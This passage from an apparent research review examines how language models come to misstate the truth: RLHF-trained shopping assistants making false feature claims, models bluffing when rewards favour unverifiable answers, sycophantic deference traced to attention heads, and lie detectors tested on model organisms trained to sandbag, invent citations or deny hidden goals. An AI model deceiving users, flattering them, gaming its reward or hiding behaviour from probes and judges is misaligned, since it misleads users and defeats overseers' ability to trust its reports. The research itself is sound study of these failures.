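To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model whether the product had the feature, offered "yes" and "no" as numbered answers, and recorded the probability of the answer. They didn't examine activations, so the result shows that what the model says in a sales conversation differs from its multiple-choice answers, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that passes information about the truth to one output and not the other.

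The belief question also had two possible answers, while the replies were sorted into three categories. If the list doesn't specify a television's resolution, neither "yes" nor "no" is justified, and the model's choice may depend on how it interprets the question. This mismatch could explain some of the gap between belief and claim, especially for unknown features, where false claims were most common. Ren and colleagues' test would have caught some of these problems, because it discards cases where the model's neutral answers conflict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that answer probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

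Even a perfect score on the belief question wouldn't show that the model looked up the product's feature while writing its sales pitch. The products are fictional, so the model's only information about them is the list in its prompt. A correct answer shows that the model can look up the feature when asked directly. The claim that the model "knows but doesn't say" may then mean only that it could have looked up the feature.

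### What an internal test would have to show

When the assistant claims that an absent feature is present, it may not have looked up the feature at all. Or its activations may distinguish present features from absent ones when it makes the claim, without affecting the reply. That would be the internal counterpart of Frankfurt's indifference to truth. If the model instead uses the information to choose a better pitch, for example by changing the subject when the feature is missing, it is closer to lying.

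A probe applied where the reply mentions the feature would show whether the activations there contain the information. Researchers could then test whether the claim or the wording around it depends on that information by patching activations between conversations with and without the feature, before and after RLHF. If the patch changed the claim before RLHF but had no effect afterward, that would be good evidence that training had stopped the report from depending on the information.

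What a probe detects depends heavily on the examples used to train it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the reward favours telling the truth to an ally and a falsehood to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained on those conversations can't separate the two. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the required answer will rank every rival conversation the wrong way round.

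This happened in Gemma-2-9B, which lied to the rival in every test. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the rival ones, but a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information was therefore still there, although someone using the first probe as a truth detector might have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or no longer represented it. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the two kinds.

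Retraining the probe for each model or prompt is also risky. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B with one version of the prompt, and both classified ally conversations perfectly. On rival conversations, the probe retrained for that prompt had an AUROC of 0.080, while the one trained on a different prompt and left unchanged had 0.986. A study of the shopping assistant should therefore train its probe on both true and false claims, then keep it fixed while comparing the model before and after RLHF.

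It would also share a limitation of Jayabahu's experiment. The prompt states the bit, just as the shopping prompt states the feature, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the stated information rather than any judgement about what is true. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the training methods made it deceive reliably.

### A reward for claims that nobody can check

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closer to the test that the shopping study lacks. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles, each with some facts, some rules and a goal, and asked whether the goal followed from the facts and rules. The prompt doesn't state the answer, so the model has to work it out.

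The reward favours one answer in a way that resembles the customer's ratings. If the model answers that the goal follows but gives no valid proof, it still receives a payment $b$. If it answers that the goal doesn't follow, it must list everything that does follow, and it receives $r$ only if a checker accepts the list. When the goal doesn't follow, a bluff earns $b$ for certain, while an honest attempt earns $r$ with some probability $p$, the model's success rate. Honesty pays better on average when

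$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

With a success rate of 0.77 and a reward of 1 for a valid list, honesty gets an average reward of 0.77. That is more than a bluff rewarded with 0.5 but less than one rewarded with 0.9. The researchers tested the rule on the puzzles, on finding bugs in programs and on school mathematics. No run above the threshold, where honesty gets the higher average reward, ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Below it, models usually ended up bluffing, although some recovered because training with the checker improved their success rate in time. Raising the reward for the honest answer doesn't solve the problem by itself. At three times the break-even value, two programming models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

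Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to distinguish between puzzles whose goals follow and puzzles whose goals don't. They then applied it to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores of the puzzles whose goals don't follow had all risen, so with its original threshold the probe labelled 55–98% of them as "follows", as the models themselves did. In models that stayed honest or became honest again, the probe was 91–99.6% accurate with the original threshold.

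This supports the view that rewarding unsupported claims can change a model's reports without erasing the distinction between true and false. It also fits the finding that truth directions mostly survive ordinary post-training. However, the original model was honest on about 99% of the puzzles whose goals don't follow, so truth and the model's upcoming answer almost always matched in the probe's data, which is the problem Jayabahu describes. The upward shift may mean that the probe partly tracks the answer. This is a weaker explanation for the remaining separation, because the collapsed models gave nearly all the puzzles the same answer, though small differences in how close they came to answering honestly could contribute.

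The probe also can't show what the remaining distinction does. A collapsed model might still use it to select which puzzles to attempt a proof for, or might not use it. Bluffing received more reward than honesty in these runs, so on the modern-history account, the new reward did not maintain any function the signal had of informing reports.

### Larger models and broader rewards

The shopping models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and were trained with rewards for only one kind of conversation. Some of the effect carried over to other settings. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8b on new scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant and found that RLHF increased its use of empty rhetoric, paltering, vague wording and unverified claims by about 8–10% each, much less than in the shopping conversations.

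They also measured the Bullshit Index of two larger commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and reported 0.952 and 0.987. These scores are weak evidence of indifference to the truth. The researchers used only scenarios in which some negative fact was true, such as a fund's high risk, and checked whether the model believed it and whether its reply disclosed it. If a model believes nearly all of these facts, its beliefs hardly vary, so the correlation between belief and disclosure can be close to zero whatever the model discloses. The correlations printed beside the scores, −0.48 and −0.13, are also about ten times too large to give those index values, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The scores also couldn't show that RLHF was responsible, because there is no pre-RLHF version of either model for comparison.

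Preference training doesn't seem to increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared public models of up to 70 billion parameters, with and without preference training, and found no significant difference in how often they faked answers. Whether training damages honesty may depend less on using preferences than on whether the people giving them can check the claims they reward.

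### Feedback after the consequences are known

The same group had already tried to fix the reward. In ordinary RLHF, customers rate a conversation by how well they expect their purchase to turn out, and the assistant can raise those expectations with false claims. In Liang and colleagues' method, hindsight simulation, the simulated customer chooses a product, learns whether it has the required feature, and only then gives a preference. A false claim about a television now tends to earn a poor rating because the customer discovers the truth before rating the conversation.

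They measured the result by the customer's utility, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, Llama-2-7b ended with an average utility of −0.71, although the simulated customers were almost completely satisfied. With hindsight feedback, it reached 0.18. The improvement didn't require an especially good simulator, since utility still reached 0.12 when Llama-2-7b simulated the outcomes itself.

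In a study with 200 people, the researchers compared versions of Llama-3-8b trained in the two ways. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
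| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants were almost equally popular at first, so immediate ratings could not have shown which was better. Hindsight training also modestly improved average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests, which was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8b, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Hindsight feedback rewards the model for basing its claims on the list of features, because only claims that match the list reliably lead to good purchases. The experiment measured purchases and answers rather than beliefs or activations, so it does not show whether training strengthened an existing link between the truth and the model's reports or built a new one.

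Training with hindsight also rewards a true statement only if the customer later learns whether it was true. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The list included two that had them, at $950 and $770, and a third with no information on whether its racks were adjustable. A version of Llama-2-7b trained with hindsight said that only the $950 dishwasher was suitable. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. Feedback on that purchase would confirm that the racks were adjustable, but the customer would never learn about the cheaper machine.

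## How a user's stated opinion overrides the model's own answer

The shopping assistants made false claims that customers would like to hear. A model can also abandon a correct answer because the user states a different one. For example, it may answer "helium" to a multiple-choice question, then switch to "hydrogen" when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". This form of sycophancy suits experiments on activations because researchers can compare runs of the same question with and without the opinion. Researchers disagree about whether the model still represents the user's answer as false and agrees anyway, or whether the opinion changes what it represents as true.

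### Reading off the answer at each layer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of similar size MMLU questions, each preceded by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" that always named a wrong option. On average, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time. The figure includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often an opinion displaced a correct answer. When the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor, the rate changed by at most 4.4% in any model. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the opinion began "I believe" than when the prompt attributed it to someone else.

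To find out when the preference changes, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the activation at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. They then rescaled the logits of the four options at each layer:

$$DS(x)=\frac{l_x-l_{\min}}{l_{\max}-l_{\min}}$$

If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 3, the scores are 0.25, 1, 0 and 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the correct option and the user's option had similar scores in the first ten layers and separated between layers 16 and 19. After that, the correct option scored higher unless the user had stated an opinion, in which case the user's option did. The correct option never had a strong lead when the user stated an opinion, so the lens gives no sign that the model settles on the right answer and then drops it. However, the lens can read only information that is already in the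 form of an output, so it would miss a truth signal that lay along some other direction.

Wang and colleagues also patched activations between the two runs. In Llama, copying from the run without the opinion reduced agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. They patched the layer where the two runs differed most, which in Llama was the last one, layer 32. Almost no computation remains at that point, so the patch mostly copies a finished answer. The experiment shows that late activations determine the output, but not where the opinion first took effect.

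### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, by Manav Pandey, argues that the model registers the user's error. Pandey used two kinds of prompt. In the sycophancy prompts, the user answers a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the "factual lying" prompts, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false, with no user opinion given. Each kind had a version with a right answer and a version with a wrong one. Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much each head's average output changed between the two versions.

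Pandey compared the top 15 of Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads in each ranking and found that 13 appeared in both. Two random sets of 15 would share about 1.1 heads on average (15 × 15/208). Across twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Important heads clustering in certain layers could explain this overlap, so Pandey also shuffled the heads within each layer. In all eight models tested this way, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 matched the real overlap.

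Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge.

Silencing the heads made Gemma agree more, so they must normally help it reject false opinions, as one would expect of a truth signal that the model uses. The result is weaker evidence that the model detects an error and agrees anyway, because that claim is about the 28% of cases where Gemma agreed with its heads intact. Gemma rejected most of the wrong opinions, so the average difference between right and wrong opinions may come mainly from those conversations. Evidence for "agree anyway" has to come from the conversations where it agreed.

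Qwen3-8B comes closer to providing this, because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set and 25 of its top 34 heads still overlapped. But its accuracy on the true-or-false questions was 50% both before and after the heads were silenced, no better than guessing, so there is little reason to think it knew the answers. Silencing the heads also lowered its agreement by 61 percentage points, whereas the same intervention raised Gemma's.

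The results for large models depend on the intervention. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the shared heads with their averages had no clear effect, but removing from the whole residual stream the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones raised agreement with wrong opinions by 10.5 points. The same removal raised agreement by 27 points in the later Llama-3.3-70B, and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. A model that agrees with every wrong opinion may have lost its truth signal, or it may just be saying yes to everything. The same doubt applies to Yu and colleagues' truth cones.

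Pandey also found that training can reduce agreement with wrong opinions while leaving the shared heads mostly in place. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and it agreed with 3.5% of wrong opinions instead of 39%. Of its top 72 heads, 51 were shared, compared with 57 in Llama-3.1-70B. In a controlled version, Pandey trained Mistral-7B to disagree with wrong opinions using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model's agreement fell from 28% to 2%, but the AUROC of probes transferred between sycophancy and lying changed by less than 0.03.

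Overlapping heads don't necessarily carry the same information. Many of the same heads also ranked highly on claims with no factual answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". But the direction separating agreement from disagreement on these claims was nearly perpendicular to the one separating true from false, with a cosine similarity below 0.14. For sycophancy and lying, the heads' cosine similarities ranged from 0.43 to 0.81.

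### Early heads for the opinion, late heads for the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, by Sixing Chen and colleagues, argues that comparing prompts that contain right opinions with prompts that contain wrong ones will find attention heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. To find heads that carry the opinion itself, they instead compared prompts with and without an opinion. They used only science questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but incorrectly once the user had named a wrong option.

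They also used a third prompt to separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of choosing a letter. This prompt left out the opinion and swapped the labels of the correct option and a wrong one, so that helium moved from (D) to (B). The model's answer again changed from D to B, but this time because the correct answer's label had changed. A component that matters for both changes probably helps to retrieve answers, while one that matters only when there is an opinion probably carries the opinion.

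They patched activations from the plain run into the label-swapped and opinion runs and measured what share of the gap in logit difference each patch closed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the last token, where the model answers, closed almost none of the gap in the label-swapped run until layer 17. In the opinion run, it began to close the gap at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

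Patching identified two groups of heads. Probes on the early heads could decode the user's answer but decoded the correct one poorly. Probes on the late heads decoded the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run, so these heads seem to carry whichever answer the model is about to give. Patching just the four strongest early heads reduced agreement from 100% to 13.5%. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

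The early heads seem to carry a reference to an option rather than its content. When Chen and colleagues copied the early heads' output into an unrelated trivia question, the probability of the wrong answer from the original question rose only about a fifth as much as when they copied the late heads' output. The reference doesn't depend on shared words. When the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it or its answer letter, eight of the ten strongest early heads stayed the same.

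Vague doubt works partly through different heads. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four of the ten strongest heads were the same, and several of the others encoded the model's original answer and suppressed it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had also traced this kind of reversal to a small set of heads in the middle layers. These heads attend more to the user's words of disagreement just before the model's second answer, and steering them reduced reversals.

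The clearest case of a model's own answer being present but overridden is when the user doubts it without suggesting another. But the model has already written that answer earlier in the conversation, so the attention heads may be carrying a copy of the text rather than information about whether it is true.

### Amplified by post-training, not created

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. A base model has no convention about who "I" and "you" are, so for both versions of the model they replaced the user's opinion with a bare assertion, "The answer is (B)". The table compares each head's effect before and after post-training.

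| | Early opinion heads | Late retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both versions | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the versions | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of post-trained effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, post-trained | 0.116 | 0.118 |

A slope of 1.01 means that the difference in effect between two late heads is almost the same size in the base and post-trained models. For early heads, the difference is about a third larger after post-training. Most of the strongest heads in the post-trained model were already among the strongest in the base model, which suggests that post-training amplified something already present. If post-training had built the opinion mechanism, these heads should have had effects near zero in the base model, and those effects shouldn't have predicted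 their later ones.

The comparison of 0.116 with 0.051 probably exaggerates the amplification. Chen and colleagues picked the ten early heads that were strongest in the post-trained model, which favours heads whose effects happened to be high there. The effects are also shares of the change that an opinion causes, so a larger value means that these heads account for more of that change, not that the model adopts the user's opinion more often.

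Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed the mechanism through several stages of training. Most of their base models already gave in to suggested answers when prompted in plain text. When both base and post-trained models were given plain text, post-training reduced this tendency in four of six model families. Comparisons in chat format could make post-training look like the cause of sycophancy, because base models rarely answered correctly in that format and so had few correct answers to abandon.

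The behaviour carried over to chat after very little training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a suggested answer. In chat format, it followed the user's suggested answer at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) likewise reports that models are significantly sycophantic by the end of pre-training and fine-tuning, and that preference training often adds little. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

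The final round of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a suggested answer or similar cue shifted the model's probabilities more after this stage than before it. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. For suggested answers, the swap moved the strength of the effect in each version 61–73% of the way to its strength in the other.

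That final stage rewarded answers that can be verified automatically, not answers that please a user, so the amplification may be a by-product, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. Perhaps the reward favoured closer attention to the prompt, and greater deference came with it. The mechanism has a more obvious use in pre-training. After the text "The answer is (B)", a base model that predicts "B" again usually predicts the text correctly, even if B is the wrong answer. On the selected-effect account, the early heads' original function may be to carry forward claims made earlier in a passage, and an assistant that repeats a user's mistake would still be using them that way.

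### A signal about the user, or about the prompt

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether it matters that a wrong claim comes from the user. They asked four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, questions the models could answer, and included a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it came from the user. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

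The models adopted the user's opinion about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. If they were agreeing to please the user, they should have agreed less often in the first case. The user still had some special influence, since an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

In two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 weights using examples of models giving in to users, then set those weights to zero. The models gave in less often and largely kept their general abilities. But they also followed credible sources less, even when the source was right and the model had been wrong. When the researchers selected weights using examples with credible sources instead, about a third were the same as in the original selection, compared with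 70–85% when they repeated the original selection on new samples. Giving in to users and following credible sources therefore share part of a mechanism.

The heads that Gupta and colleagues found are not specific to users either. In three models, patching eight heads reversed 69–92% of the answer switches caused by four kinds of cue, including an irrelevant fact about an option and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. The bare assertion in the base-model comparison did not involve a user. The early signal is therefore better described as information about which answer the prompt favours than as information about the user.

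Sycophancy is hard to remove without also making a model less responsive to correct suggestions. In Gemma-2-2B, reducing attention to the sentence "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal level removed 75% of the switches to wrong answers that the sentence had caused, but also 76% of the improvement it had produced when X was correct. Among the commercial models, those that adopted fewer of users' suggestions also adopted fewer suggestions from reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from reliable sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

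### Kinds of sycophancy that differ between models

Most of these experiments use factual questions with lettered answers. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two kinds of longer conversation, in which the user pushes back after the assistant either corrects a false claim or stays neutral on a matter of opinion. They trained probes to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that didn't.

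| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on facts, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The first four rows are AUROC scores. Gemma seems to represent both kinds of sycophancy in much the same way, while Llama largely separates them. The steering results fit this pattern, since steering Llama with the direction from opinion conversations changed its rate of opinion sycophancy by 59%, while the direction from factual conversations changed it by 19%.

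Baez and colleagues measured activations at the end of the finished conversation, so the probes may detect that the reply concedes the point, regardless of why the model conceded. A shared signal for "you're right" would be enough to explain the Gemma result. Still, because the two models differ, a circuit found with factual questions in Llama may not explain how Llama endorses opinions, or how Gemma behaves.

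*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divided sycophancy by motive. Gemma-2 was prompted to play someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the replies identified the prompted motive with 57.8% accuracy, whereas probes on the activations identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Since the prompts described different characters, the probes could partly have been detecting the instructions. A probe still reached 96.7% accuracy when the instructions were replaced with situations designed to produce each motive, but it could have been detecting differences between the situations.

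Adding the warmth direction to a neutral run reproduced 86% of the change in behaviour, and adding the approval-seeking direction reproduced 98%. Removing the directions from runs where the model was playing a character changed the output by less than 7%. The directions can produce these kinds of agreement, but the model doesn't depend on them. Jain and colleagues also found that the three conditions used largely the same attention heads, so different representations don't imply separate circuits.

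### Overruled, altered or bypassed

When a model agrees with a user's false answer, the output alone doesn't show whether the user's opinion changed the model's truth signal or overrode it. Suppose a model accepts the user's answer when $t+o$ is positive, where $t$ is its truth signal for that answer and $o$ is the direct influence of the opinion. For a false answer, $t$ is −2 before the user says anything. If the opinion adds $o=3$, the total is 1 and the model agrees, although its truth signal still marks the answer as false. If the opinion instead raises $t$ to 1 and $o$ is 0, the total is also 1, but the signal now marks the false answer as true.

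The user's opinion might also cause the model to retrieve the option the user named, without the truth signal affecting the choice. The sum does not account for this possibility. Interventions on conversations where the model gave in would distinguish the three possibilities.

| Test | Truth signal overruled | Truth signal altered | Truth signal bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the signal for the user's answer | Still false | Now true | May still be false |
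| Restore its value from the run without the opinion | Model still agrees | Model stops agreeing | Model still agrees |
| Double its current value | Model stops agreeing | Model still agrees | Model still agrees |

In the example, doubling an overruled signal gives −4 + 3 = −1, which is enough to reject the answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the evidence suggests that the user's opinion affects the answer through a separate signal that bypasses the model's usual route. Early attention heads carry the option favoured in the prompt, and patching a few of them restores most of the correct answers. Without patching, late heads retrieve the user's option as they normally retrieve the correct one. Neither the logit lens nor probes on these heads showed a correct answer forming and then being overridden.

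When the user asks "Am I correct?", the model has to judge a claim instead of choosing an option, and a truth signal seems to matter more. Removing the direction that separates right from wrong opinions increased agreement in several models, which is expected if the signal normally makes a model less likely to agree with a false claim. When one of these models does agree with a false claim, it may be overriding the signal, or the user's opinion could have changed the signal in only those conversations. Pandey's averages can't distinguish these explanations because they don't isolate those cases. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found weaker separation of sycophantic answers in chat models, which fits either explanation.

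To tell whether a model that gives in has come to believe the user or still holds its original answer, researchers would need a truth probe. Jayabahu's experiments suggest training it on examples where the truth and the expected answer differ. Researchers would keep the probe fixed and apply it before the reply begins, only in conversations where the model then gives in. They could also test belief by asking about a consequence the user hasn't mentioned. With "I believe the answer is hydrogen" still in the prompt, they could replace the original question with one about how many protons the gas has. The model should answer one if it has come to believe the user, and two if it still takes the gas to be helium.

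## Lie detectors tested on models whose beliefs were checked

A model that repeats a user's mistake may be lying or may have come to believe it, and the same uncertainty affects tests of lie detectors. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, and a detector flags 60 out of 100 such statements as lies. If the model still believes that the sky is blue, the detector has missed 40 lies. But fine-tuning may have changed the model's belief or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex, in which case some of the 40 statements were not lies and the detector was right not to flag them. The 60% score therefore means little without separate evidence of what the model believed.

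Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked for such evidence in seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. They found little sign that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Some developers had checked only the models' behaviour. Many had also used Llama-3.3-70B, whose self-reports are unreliable. Without any special training, it confessed to four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

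Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false when making it, whatever the model's intent. Verifying that a model holds a hidden belief requires some way of detecting the lie, so a test with verified beliefs can include only lies that at least one method can detect.

### Thirteen models with something to hide

Cooney and colleagues trained seven types of model organism. One avoids helping with anything that harms animals, one overpraises the work of Anthropic researchers, one invents citations when discussing AI safety, and one promotes itself. Two others treat every user as female or every user as male. The last makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The researchers trained each type from both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They dropped one of the 14 models because it didn't lie consistently.

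The researchers began with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that described the hidden behaviour and told Qwen to acknowledge it in its written reasoning but deny it in its answer. Qwen answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, along with some ordinary trivia, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the responses. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on the corrected responses, so that it would behave as if the prompt were still there.

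To check the beliefs, they kept only responses whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief. Such reasoning is weak evidence by itself, because the model had learned to write it from examples. They also gave three of the seven types new questions where the belief would affect the answer without being mentioned. For instance, they asked the models that treat users as female to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, which requires choosing between a masculine and a feminine adjective.

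The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. A rate below 100% is expected, because a model can often give a good answer without using the belief. On 94% of new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. For the other four types, the evidence of belief comes mainly from the written reasoning.

### Four detectors

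The first detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation, including the tested model's written reasoning but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the tested model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

The instruction-pair probe is trained on factual sentences, each paired once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. Its scores are averaged over the model's reply. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the model is asked whether it has just lied, and the probe uses the activation at the "yes" or "no". Its training data include models that admit their lies and models that deny them, so a "no" doesn't reveal whether the earlier answer was honest.

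The fourth detector is a classifier that uses the model's answer probabilities instead of its activations. After a possible lie, the model gets 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the two answers. Cooney and colleagues trained this classifier and both probes separately for each model, and set the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

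### Prompted lies and trained lies

They first tested the detectors on models answering trivia questions, using 64 system prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The 31 models ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it doesn't flag. A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by capability and by detector accuracy gave the same order. But the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B and only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison.

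The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the models trained to lie. The table gives medians, with prompted lies by the original Qwen models for comparison.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

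The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, so they rank lies above honest statements equally well. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe comes close to that, but the instruction-pair probe loses most of that margin over chance because its threshold suits ordinary replies and is wrong for these conversations. The instruction-pair probe had an earlier threshold problem too. Its inventors reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in role-playing scenarios with a 1% false alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues traced this result to an apparent error in the code that set the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73%.

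To find out whether fine-tuning caused the drop, they also tested the original Qwen 3.5 model with the gender instructions still in its prompt. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still scored near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened it. Fine-tuning may have made the lies harder to detect, or it may have given the model a weaker belief about the user's gender than a prompt that states it outright does.

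### Why the written reasoning favours the judge

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, far above the other detectors, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this score is partly an artefact of their method. Their filter keeps only the denials in which the model writes about its belief in its reasoning, which the judge can read. If a model held a belief during 100 denials but wrote about it in only 60, the test would include only those 60. The judge could catch nearly all of them and miss all of the other 40, and those misses wouldn't lower its score.

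The judge depended heavily on the model's written reasoning to detect prompted lies. Its balanced accuracy was 0.95 on Qwen 3.6 27B but only 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. A judge that sees only a wrong answer to a trivia question can't tell whether the model lied or made a mistake.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think detectors could more plausibly serve as one of several auditing tools, since even a signal that only correlates with lying can help find harmful behaviour.

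### A retest with larger probes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested larger probes on the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms. They trained the probes on 152,980 conversations, most of which had a reply that agreed with or contradicted an earlier statement. Their best-known result comes from a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, then compared its false denials with its true ones. The probe had no access to the written reasoning.

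The AUROC was above 0.90 for four of the seven organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about gender. These figures can be compared with the 0.75 in the table above, but not with the balanced accuracies. They suggest that small probes and narrow training data caused much of the earlier failure. However, a much simpler method worked about as well. After the denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. Across all the organisms they tested, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

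The probe did badly on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model's deliberate mistakes. But the model had reasoned about underperforming in 94% of its responses to new maths questions, and the researchers had kept only denials whose written reasoning indicated a lie. So either the probe missed real lies or the model had learned to write that reasoning without believing it. The labels can't be used to test the probe if its failures are treated as evidence that the labels are wrong.

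They also trained an organism whose goal depends on the customer. It steers enterprise customers who ask about renting processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free users, it behaves like the original model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. The free-user denials concern the same goal, so the probe isn't just reacting to a familiar subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal.

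### Default belief and anti-factual personas

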